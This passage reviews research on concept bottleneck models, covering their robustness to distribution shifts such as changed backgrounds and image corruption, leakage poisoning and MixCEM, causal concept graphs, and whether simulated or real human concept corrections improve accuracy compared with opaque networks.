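
*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a bottleneck can fail. The concept predictor may predict concepts incorrectly even though they haven't changed, for instance because of noise in the image. The label predictor may rely on a concept whose link to the label held only in the training data. Or the concept set may leave out a concept the model needs in the new setting.

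*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) gives an extreme example of a misleading link, in which most of the training pictures of beds also showed cats but the test pictures showed dogs. When the researchers removed the "cat" concept from a linear bottleneck, its accuracy on beds fell to zero, which they take to mean it had relied entirely on the cats. Naming the concepts made this shortcut easy to find, but the model could not recognise beds without it.

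### The TravelingBirds test

In TravelingBirds, each species has its own type of background during training and a different one in the test. Koh and colleagues obtained these error rates, where each ± covers two standard deviations across random seeds.

| Model | Species wrong (%) | Concepts wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard end-to-end network | 62.7 ± 1.3 | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 48.2 ± 1.8 | 6.9 ± 0.2 |
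| Sequential bottleneck | 49.6 ± 0.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 |
| Independent bottleneck | 48.2 ± 0.8 | 7.2 ± 0.2 |

The bottlenecks' error rates were 13 to 14.5 percentage points lower than the standard network's, whereas on the ordinary bird photographs they had been 2.4 to 6.8 points higher. Koh and colleagues attribute the reversal to species sharing concepts. In the training photographs, each species appears against one type of background, so the background helps predict the species. But if sixty species have black wings, black wings appear against sixty types of background, and no single background is a good clue to the concept.

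Sharing concepts between species weakens the background shortcut but doesn't remove it. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so the background still determines all 112 labels in the training data. A concept predictor could memorise which sixty backgrounds go with black wings, although learning to recognise a black wing is probably easier. The concept error was about twice as high as on ordinary photographs, which suggests that the predictors used the backgrounds to some extent, though pasted birds may also be harder to recognise.

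The comparison doesn't include a multitask network, so we can't tell whether the bottleneck itself helped or whether learning the attributes would have been enough. Koh and colleagues call the test a toy experiment and warn that an arbitrary set of concepts won't necessarily make a model more robust. Robustness depends on both the concepts and the shift.

### Later comparisons with opaque classifiers

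Many recent concept models use frozen features from a pretrained network such as CLIP, so they are easy to compare with an opaque classifier on the same features. Choi and colleagues made this comparison under several kinds of shift. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) made it under ten types of image corruption, including noise, fog and dead pixels.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the shift. The opaque baseline is a linear probe. The post-hoc model represents each concept as a direction in the feature space, and the label-free model follows the method of Oikarinen and colleagues. The first five rows come from Choi and colleagues and the last two from Zhang and colleagues, who averaged over the ten corruptions at medium severity.

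| Shift | Linear probe | Post-hoc model | Label-free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 93.3 → 84.1 | 92.6 → 82.6 | 95.2 → 81.2 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 66.7 → 55.3 | 66.0 → 51.5 | 68.4 → 52.2 |
| Waterbirds, changed backgrounds | 97.4 → 54.1 | 97.8 → 32.0 | 98.8 → 46.2 |
| Metashift, changed surroundings | 97.3 → 80.4 | 97.9 → 84.5 | 98.0 → 83.7 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides from other hospitals | 92.1 → 93.7 | 89.1 → 89.7 | 94.2 → 91.8 |
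| ImageNet, corrupted images | 79.7 → 56.7 | 72.0 → 49.7 | 75.5 → 53.2 |
| CUB, corrupted images | 81.4 → 59.1 | 77.7 → 50.8 | 75.1 → 39.7 |

Both concept models lost less accuracy than the probe on Metashift and ImageNet, though the difference on ImageNet was under a percentage point. The probe lost less on the other five datasets.

Waterbirds resembles TravelingBirds but has only two classes, water birds and land birds, and two kinds of background. Random guessing would score 50%, so the concept models' scores of 32% and 46% suggest that they relied on the backgrounds. With only two classes, a concept such as "webbed feet" appears almost entirely against water, so sharing the concept between species no longer separates it from the background. A general list of concepts may also include the scenery.

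Among models that had not been adapted to the new images, zero-shot CLIP was the most accurate on both Waterbirds (61%) and Metashift (95%). CLIP is an opaque model, and it had never learned from the biased training images. "Zero-shot" means that it classifies a picture without extra training, by choosing the class name closest to it.

Choi and colleagues also propose CONDA, a method that adapts a bottleneck to new images without their labels. It adjusts the concept directions until the concept scores resemble those from training, updates the label predictor, and adds some new concept directions. In place of true labels, it uses the predictions of the linear probe or zero-shot CLIP, whichever is more confident. CONDA raised the two concept models to 61% and 63% on Waterbirds and to 94% on Metashift. These results are so close to zero-shot CLIP's that most of the improvement may come from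 imitating CLIP, an opaque model that was already robust.

### How corruption changes the concepts

Zhang and colleagues ran a clean and a corrupted version of each image through the models. At the highest level of corruption, the two versions' image features were still broadly similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.72. But the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet images and 89% to 100% of bird images, depending on the model.

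The effect was strongest in a third model, DCBM, whose concepts are groups of similar image crops. Its raw concept scores differ very little between images, so the model divides each score by its usual spread before predicting the label. In one picture of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The usual spread was only 0.00003, so this change reduced the rescaled score from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model predicted an egret. It still supplied a list of concepts as an explanation, without warning the user that the list had changed.

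The changes in ranking don't always widen the accuracy gap. When moderately corrupted images replaced clean ones, the label-free model's gap to the linear probe grew from 6.3 to 19.4 points on CUB but shrank from 4.2 to 3.5 on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't show how much of the lost accuracy each stage of the model causes.

They also tried removing the least stable concepts. For each concept $k$, they measured the average change in its score,

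$$d_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big|a_k(\text{corrupted}) - a_k(\text{clean})\big|,$$

and retrained the label predictor on the concepts that changed least. On corrupted images, the retrained models gained about one point on ImageNet and between 1.8 and 9.5 points on CUB, while random subsets of the same size never helped. Leaving one type of corruption out when measuring $d_k$ gave similar results, so the method doesn't seem to require knowing the exact corruption in advance. The largest improvement raised DCBM from 35.1% to 44.6% on CUB, still 14.5 points below the linear probe.

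### Medical images

On Camelyon17, the clearest medical comparison in the table, the label-free model was 2 points more accurate than the probe on the original data but 2 points less accurate on slides from other hospitals. The shift was mild, since the probe did slightly better on the new slides than on the original ones.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) trained a concept model on 361 ovarian ultrasound samples from the Mayo Clinic. The model was about as accurate as an opaque ensemble, both on 164 test samples of the same kind and on 644 samples from a different distribution. Editing the concepts and then fine-tuning the model noticeably improved its accuracy on the second set. Because that improvement partly reflects the extra tuning, the result before tuning is the fairer comparison, and it suggests that the bottleneck neither helped nor hurt much.

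Correcting concepts by hand is less dependable on shifted medical images. According to *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025), it often requires specialist knowledge and doesn't improve accuracy consistently across datasets.

### Leakage poisoning

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that correcting a model's concepts works much less well on shifted images when the model uses concept embeddings or side channels. They call this leakage poisoning. For example, a radiologist can often still recognise a bone spur in an x-ray whose noise has confused such a model, but correcting that concept may not fix the model's prediction.

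In a concept embedding model, the presence vector for "red wing" depends on the photograph. Suppose it is usually between $(2, 1)$ and $(5, -1)$, and noise changes it to $(30, -20)$. If a birdwatcher confirms that the wing is red, the model still passes that vector to the label predictor, which was never trained on anything like it. In a plain bottleneck with soft concepts, the same correction sets the score to 1 whatever the image looks like. Once someone has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives the same input for a noisy photograph as for a clean one, so its accuracy is the same on both.

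Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues see a trade-off, because a shift in the data can distort the extra information that makes up for missing concepts.

Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector for presence and another for absence, and adds a part that depends on the image. For a concept that is present, the vector is

$$c_i^{+} = \bar{c}_i^{+} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{+}(x),$$

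where $\bar{c}_i^{+}$ is the fixed vector, $r_i^{+}(x)$ is the image-dependent part, and $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits. The model tends to be less certain about concepts in shifted images, and the formula then reduces the image-dependent part. With a probability of 0.99, the model keeps 92% of that part. It keeps 53% with a probability of 0.9 and none with a probability of 0.5.

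Training also includes a loss for predicting the label from the fixed vectors and the true concepts alone, so that the model can still work without the image-dependent part. For the same reason, training randomly drops that part for some concepts.

MixCEM was 76.5% accurate on ordinary bird photographs with all 112 concepts, compared with 76.7% for a concept embedding model and 71.2% for an opaque network. With a quarter of the concepts and noise in 5% of the pixels, MixCEM scored 29.7% and the concept embedding model 24.1% before any corrections. Both had scored above 74% without the noise, so MixCEM was only slightly more robust until someone corrected its concepts.

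Correcting the concepts made a larger difference. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wanted corrected models to do at least as well on shifted images as the best possible guess from the corrected concepts alone. MixCEM usually met this standard, except on CIFAR-10 and in part of the CelebA test. The other models with extra information generally didn't. But corrections didn't always bring MixCEM back to its accuracy on normal images, and it can't fully block the distorted information when the shift makes a concept unrecognisable to the expert as well.

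The researchers also repeated the TravelingBirds test. With the full concept set and no corrections, the most accurate model on the reshuffled backgrounds was a probabilistic bottleneck whose concept vectors are the same for every image. The researchers suggest that fixed vectors help by keeping information unrelated to the concepts, such as the background, from reaching the label predictor. With fewer concepts, MixCEM was the most accurate.

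Causal CGM has the same weakness, since its arrows carry concept embeddings. When Dominici and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 images, correcting all the concepts helped a plain bottleneck more than it helped Causal CGM. They attribute part of the difference to embeddings that fell outside their range during training.

### Familiar attributes in new combinations

*SUB* changes the bird itself, rather than the background or noise, by giving it one attribute that is new for its species, such as a yellow crown on a blue jay. Its 38,400 synthetic images cover 768 combinations of species and attribute.

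Given such a request, ordinary image generators tend to draw a normal blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures together, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that naturally has a yellow crown. In the early steps of generation, they averaged the similar parts of the two pictures, which gave the jay a yellow crown. After automatic filtering and a human check, people judged 98.9% of the attribute labels correct.

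The table shows how often a model reported the new attribute and how often it correctly left out the old one. The last column is the average of the two.

| Model | Reports new attribute (%) | Leaves out old attribute (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3 | 54.0 | 44.2 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 66.5 |
| Independent bottleneck, per-image labels | 32.8 | 73.6 | 53.2 |
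| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

The average matters because a model could score 100% on new attributes by predicting "yes" for everything. Random predictions would average 50%, so the concept embedding model did better than chance overall. The plain bottlenecks with species-wide labels did no better than chance and predicted the old attribute almost half the time, and per-image labels helped only a little.

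Large pretrained models such as CLIP, which supply the concept scores for many label-free models, have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. When choosing one attribute from a list, the best model picked the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for random choice and 92.4% for people. The models picked the old attribute about 18% to 27% of the time, so they also tend to predict the attribute that is normal for the species.

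Robustness first requires a concept predictor that still works on new images, and *SUB* shows that this requirement often isn't met. *SUB* doesn't show that concept models are worse than opaque networks on unusual birds, because it measures only concept accuracy and has no opaque baseline for naming the species.

### Do concept graphs help?

De Felice and colleagues tested whether a causal graph could stop their model, C²BM, from using a misleading link. The model had to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The researchers coloured all the odd digits green in the training data and all the even digits green in the test data.

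The causal discovery algorithm found a link between colour and the label, and the language model that checks the graph correctly removed it. Every model, including C²BM, still failed on the test images. Removing the link stopped the label from depending directly on the colour concept, but the network that recognises the digit could still use colour. For example, if every green digit in training was odd, the network could be more likely to mistake a green 4 for a 9.

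The graph helped once someone corrected the digit. C²BM's label accuracy then rose to about 90%, a larger improvement than any other model achieved, because its label no longer depended on colour. This shows that the graph fixed the step from concepts to label, but it is weak evidence of robustness, since supplying the correct digit in effect supplies the answer. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder is not guaranteed to work on shifted data.

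Dominici and colleagues also suggest that users could join two separately trained Causal CGMs at test time, one linking $a$ to $b$ and the other $b$ to $c$, even if the models came from different datasets or types of data. They call this a form of out-of-distribution generalisation, because no training example linked $a$ to $c$. A standard concept bottleneck model would need a new label predictor to do the same.

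They illustrate the idea with a diagram but report no experiment on it.

Embeddings could make joining the models harder than it looks in the diagram. The second model learned to predict $c$ from its own encoder's vectors for $b$. If the new images suit only the first encoder, the second encoder may produce unfamiliar vectors, and the first encoder's vectors may represent $b$ differently. A graph whose arrows carried only a yes or no would avoid this problem, because both models would use the same two values for $b$.

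## Can human corrections make up for lost accuracy?

In simulations, correcting a concept model's mistakes can make it more accurate than an opaque network. With real people the benefit has been much smaller. In the larger of two recent user studies, people who could edit a model's concepts were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only its answer. Researchers have also found ways to correct opaque networks, so being correctable isn't by itself a reason to choose a less accurate model.

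### What the comparison measures

Suppose an opaque network identifies 80% of birds correctly and a concept model 76%. If a birdwatcher's corrections raise the concept model to 85%, it ends up five points ahead. Skirzyński and colleagues call this difference the gain. If $A$ is a model's accuracy, $A_{\text{corr}}$ its accuracy after corrections, $f$ the concept model and $f_0$ the opaque network, then

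$$\text{Gain} = A_{\text{corr}}(f) - A(f_0) = \big[A_{\text{corr}}(f) - A(f)\big] - \big[A(f_0) - A(f)\big].$$

The first bracket is the improvement from corrections (9 points here) and the second is the accuracy gap (4 points). Corrections make up for lost accuracy when the improvement is larger than the gap.

Comparing a corrected concept model with an opaque network favours the concept model, because only it gets information from someone who has looked at the photograph. To find out whether the concepts themselves helped, we also need to know how accurate the person is alone and how accurate they are when shown the opaque network's answer. Simulations don't measure either.

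Corrections also take time. For tasks where a model handles routine cases and passes the rest to a person, Skirzyński and colleagues measure the work saved as the share of cases the model handles minus the average share of concepts the person checks. One of their test tasks is deciding whether a Sudoku board is valid, with one concept for each of its 27 rows, columns and blocks. Suppose a model can settle 20% of boards alone, and 40% if a person checks an average of 2.7 concepts (10%) per board. The work saved rises from 20% to only 30%.

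### Simulated corrections to knees and birds

Koh and colleagues simulated a perfect expert by replacing predicted concepts with the values recorded in the dataset. On the knee x-rays, replacing just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bottleneck models had already matched the standard network, so this put their error well below its error.

The bird models were less accurate than end-to-end networks. Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only when that part of the bird was visible. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, partly because they chose the groups in random order.

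How much corrections helped depended heavily on how the model was trained. The independent knee model did slightly worse than the others before any corrections but best after all ten, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what corrections supply. A joint knee model with a concept weight of 0.01 instead of 1 got slightly worse when given the true values, because its concept scores no longer matched the annotations well. Replacing the small nonlinear label predictor with a linear one also made corrections less effective, although accuracy beforehand was similar, and Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why. The model with the best uncorrected accuracy may therefore respond poorly to corrections.

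Correcting a concept to its true value can still turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), simulated corrections raised accuracy on the CUB birds from 76.46% to 83.16%. They fixed 60.67% of the model's mistakes but made 9.92% of its correct answers wrong, so about 830 birds were newly classified correctly and 440 were newly misclassified. Shuffling which concept each correction applied to reduced accuracy to 53.54%, so the improvement depended on editing the right concepts.

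The simulations on CUB also overstate how much corrections help, because the concept labels are the same for every bird of a species, so supplying enough "true" values nearly identifies the species. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic for this reason, and because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

### Corrections that spread through a graph

In a Causal CGM, correcting one variable also updates its descendants. Dominici and colleagues measured this benefit as the average change in accuracy across the uncorrected variables. On CelebA, seven corrections raised accuracy on these variables by an average of about 15 percentage points. The standard bottleneck and the concept embedding model improved by a similar amount only after corrections to all 11 concepts.

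Before making any corrections, Dominici and colleagues altered the inputs to make the models less accurate. This left more mistakes to fix than ordinary photographs would, so the 15 points don't measure how much a user would gain in normal use. They also corrected concepts in a different order, starting with those that had the most descendants in the graph model and those that the model predicted worst in the other two.

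The measure favours the graph model because it averages accuracy over the variables not yet corrected, and in a standard bottleneck a correction can change only the task label. After seven corrections to CelebA's 12 variables, five are left, so a 20-point improvement on the label raises the average by only 4 points. After 11 corrections, only the label is left, and the same improvement raises it by the full 20 points. This helps explain why the other models seem to catch up only at the very end.

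Dominici and colleagues also report results for the task label alone. Causal CGM needed three or four corrections to match the improvement that the concept embedding model reached with ten and the standard bottleneck with eleven. This is better evidence that the graph saves effort, since the graph shows which concepts can affect the label and lets the user ignore the rest. But part of the difference may come from the order of corrections. The test began with the worst-predicted concepts, whether or not they mattered for the label, while a user of a standard bottleneck could begin with the concepts that have the largest weights. Results for the learned graph also varied a lot between runs because the graph itself varied.

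The test shows that corrections help more in a graph than in a standard bottleneck. It doesn't measure the gain over an opaque network, because it had no opaque baseline; an opaque network has no concepts to correct. The simulated expert made no mistakes, so the test also doesn't measure the effect of a wrong correction, which would spread to the variable's descendants.

### What the simulations assume

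Experts can make mistakes when they correct concepts. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) deliberately set some concepts to the wrong values and found that even a low rate of mistaken corrections caused a marked loss of accuracy. Errors in the training labels also limit how much corrections can help. A model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy when every concept was corrected. When 40% of the concept labels were wrong, correcting every concept still left the model less accurate than the clean-label model was without corrections. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) allows for expert error by training models to select which concepts to hand over to a fallible expert.

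The simulations also leave out the work of finding the mistakes. Koh and colleagues' sequential bird model gets almost four of its 112 concepts wrong per photograph, so a person checking concepts at random would look at nearly 30 for each mistake found. Skirzyński and colleagues use a better strategy, starting with the concepts most likely to change the prediction. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) found that, on animal photographs, starting with the concepts whose predictions were least certain worked better than a random order.

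A correction helps only if the label predictor uses the concept as its name suggests. Laguna and colleagues found that, on synthetic data, post-hoc bottlenecks with an incomplete set of concepts became less accurate after simulated corrections. They suspect leakage is the cause.

Many of these tests also use tasks in which corrections have little practical value. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used CUB, a dataset of bird images. They see no clear practical reason for anyone to correct a bird's attributes.

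### Do people's corrections help?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested corrections with 705 people recruited online. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The material was familiar, but the concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", were rather subjective. In the other, 342 participants distinguished two unfamiliar species of sparrow by features that were easy to see, such as a striped chest.

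Each participant classified ten items under one of four conditions: no help, the model's answer only, the answer with its six concepts, or the answer with concepts they could switch on and off. In the last condition, the model's answer updated after each edit. Every participant with help saw eight correct model answers and two wrong ones, so the model alone was always 80% accurate. Participants did not learn whether their own answers were right. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

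| Task | No help | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

On the emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and the three kinds didn't differ significantly. On the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but they weren't significantly better than people who saw only the answer. Letting people edit the concepts as well as see them added at most one point.

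People corrected far fewer mistakes than a simulated expert would. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts on the emails and 33% on the sparrows, along with 9% and 5% of the correct ones. About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded those participants from the sparrow study, accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86%, significantly above the answer-only group ($p = 0.049$). This comparison is fairly weak evidence for their conclusion that interactive concepts can beat opaque support in overall accuracy, which depends on it. People who choose to edit may simply be more careful, and there was no comparable way to exclude less engaged people from the answer-only group. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it explains the whole difference, since the same exclusion didn't help in the email study. That argument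 would be stronger if the two tasks required the same kind of effort.

Seeing a model's concepts may help people notice when it is wrong. On emails that the model misclassified, participants who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. But wrong concepts may make people reject a correct answer. An exploratory analysis of the sparrow study found signs of this among people who could see the concepts but not edit them.

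A practical problem with the sparrow study is that Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and excluded far more from the group without help than from the other groups. They also stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, although the results were the same for those 400 alone.

The study also doesn't directly test whether corrections can make up for an accuracy gap, because the "opaque" system was the same concept model with its concepts hidden. Both groups therefore received equally good advice. If a real opaque network had been right 85% of the time instead of 80%, the answer-only group would have had better advice, and the small advantage of editable concepts might have disappeared.

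Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, ran a smaller pair of studies. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a model that was right on 70% of them. The seven who edited concepts were 78.6% accurate, and the other five were 78.0% accurate. The edits generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model gave weight to different concepts from the ones the experts edited.

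In the other study, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from either an accurate or a less accurate model. Showing the concepts improved their play, but people who edited concepts did not do significantly better than those who didn't. Edits did tend to help the less accurate model, which had more mistakes to fix. Bogani and colleagues point out that each group had only 13 people and players had to adjust yes-or-no concepts with a sliding scale, which may have confused them.

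Nearly half of the experts' edits, and about two-thirds of the Blackjack players', tested how the model would react instead of simply correcting an error. Such tests can help someone judge when to trust a model, but they don't fix its mistakes in the way the simulations assume.

### Making an opaque network correctable

Koh and colleagues argued that an opaque network couldn't accept this kind of correction. A probe might find "bone spur" among the network's internal features, but it was unclear how to change those features to alter that concept alone. Laguna and colleagues propose a way to do it. They first train a probe $q$ to predict the concepts from the features $z$ at some layer of the network. When a person supplies the concept values $c'$, the method looks for new features $z'$ that agree with those values but stay close to the original ones:

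$$\min_{z'}\; \lambda\, L_C\big(q(z'), c'\big) + d(z, z').$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the old and new features, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the new features match the correction more closely. The rest of the network then computes a new answer from $z'$.

Suppose a knee network has two features, $z = (1, 2)$, and the probe's score for a bone spur is $z_1 - z_2 = -1$, meaning absent. A radiologist sees a spur, so the score should be 1. The smallest change to $z$ that corrects the score gives $z' = (2, 1)$. If the network computes the grade as $z_1 + 0.5z_2$, the correction raises the grade from 2 to 2.5. But if it computes the grade as $z_1 + z_2$, the correction leaves the grade at 3, because the network doesn't use the direction the probe uses to detect spurs.

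For this second case, Laguna and colleagues fine-tune the later layers so the network gives the right answer after an edit with true concept values. The method resembles the intervention loss for side channels, and it requires concept labels only for a small validation set.

The comparison with joint bottlenecks again used simulated corrections. On synthetic data with complete concepts, the bottleneck responded to corrections much better than an untuned opaque network and about as well as a fine-tuned one. With incomplete concepts, the opaque networks were more accurate than the bottleneck, and fine-tuning made corrections more effective while keeping that advantage. On animal photographs and chest x-rays, the fine-tuned networks also did better than bottlenecks after corrections.

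In the chest x-ray task, the most practical example, corrections had little effect on untuned networks. Even before corrections, the fine-tuned network ranked an x-ray with a medical finding above one without a finding 80.8% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the original opaque network and 76.5% for the bottleneck. But the task was to detect whether an x-ray showed any finding, and most of the concepts were individual findings, such as a fracture. A radiologist who marks a fracture as present has already answered the question, so the improvement after corrections is weak evidence of how useful corrections would be in a hospital.

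This method weakens the case for accepting a less accurate bottleneck to make corrections possible, but it doesn't replace everything a bottleneck offers. An edit can only be as good as the probe, and Koh and colleagues' probes got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3.4% for their sequential bottleneck. The edited features may also still contain information about the mistaken concept, much as a side channel can. A hospital that only wants to be able to correct its model could fine-tune an accurate opaque network, but it would still need a strict bottleneck if every grade had to follow from the listed findings alone.
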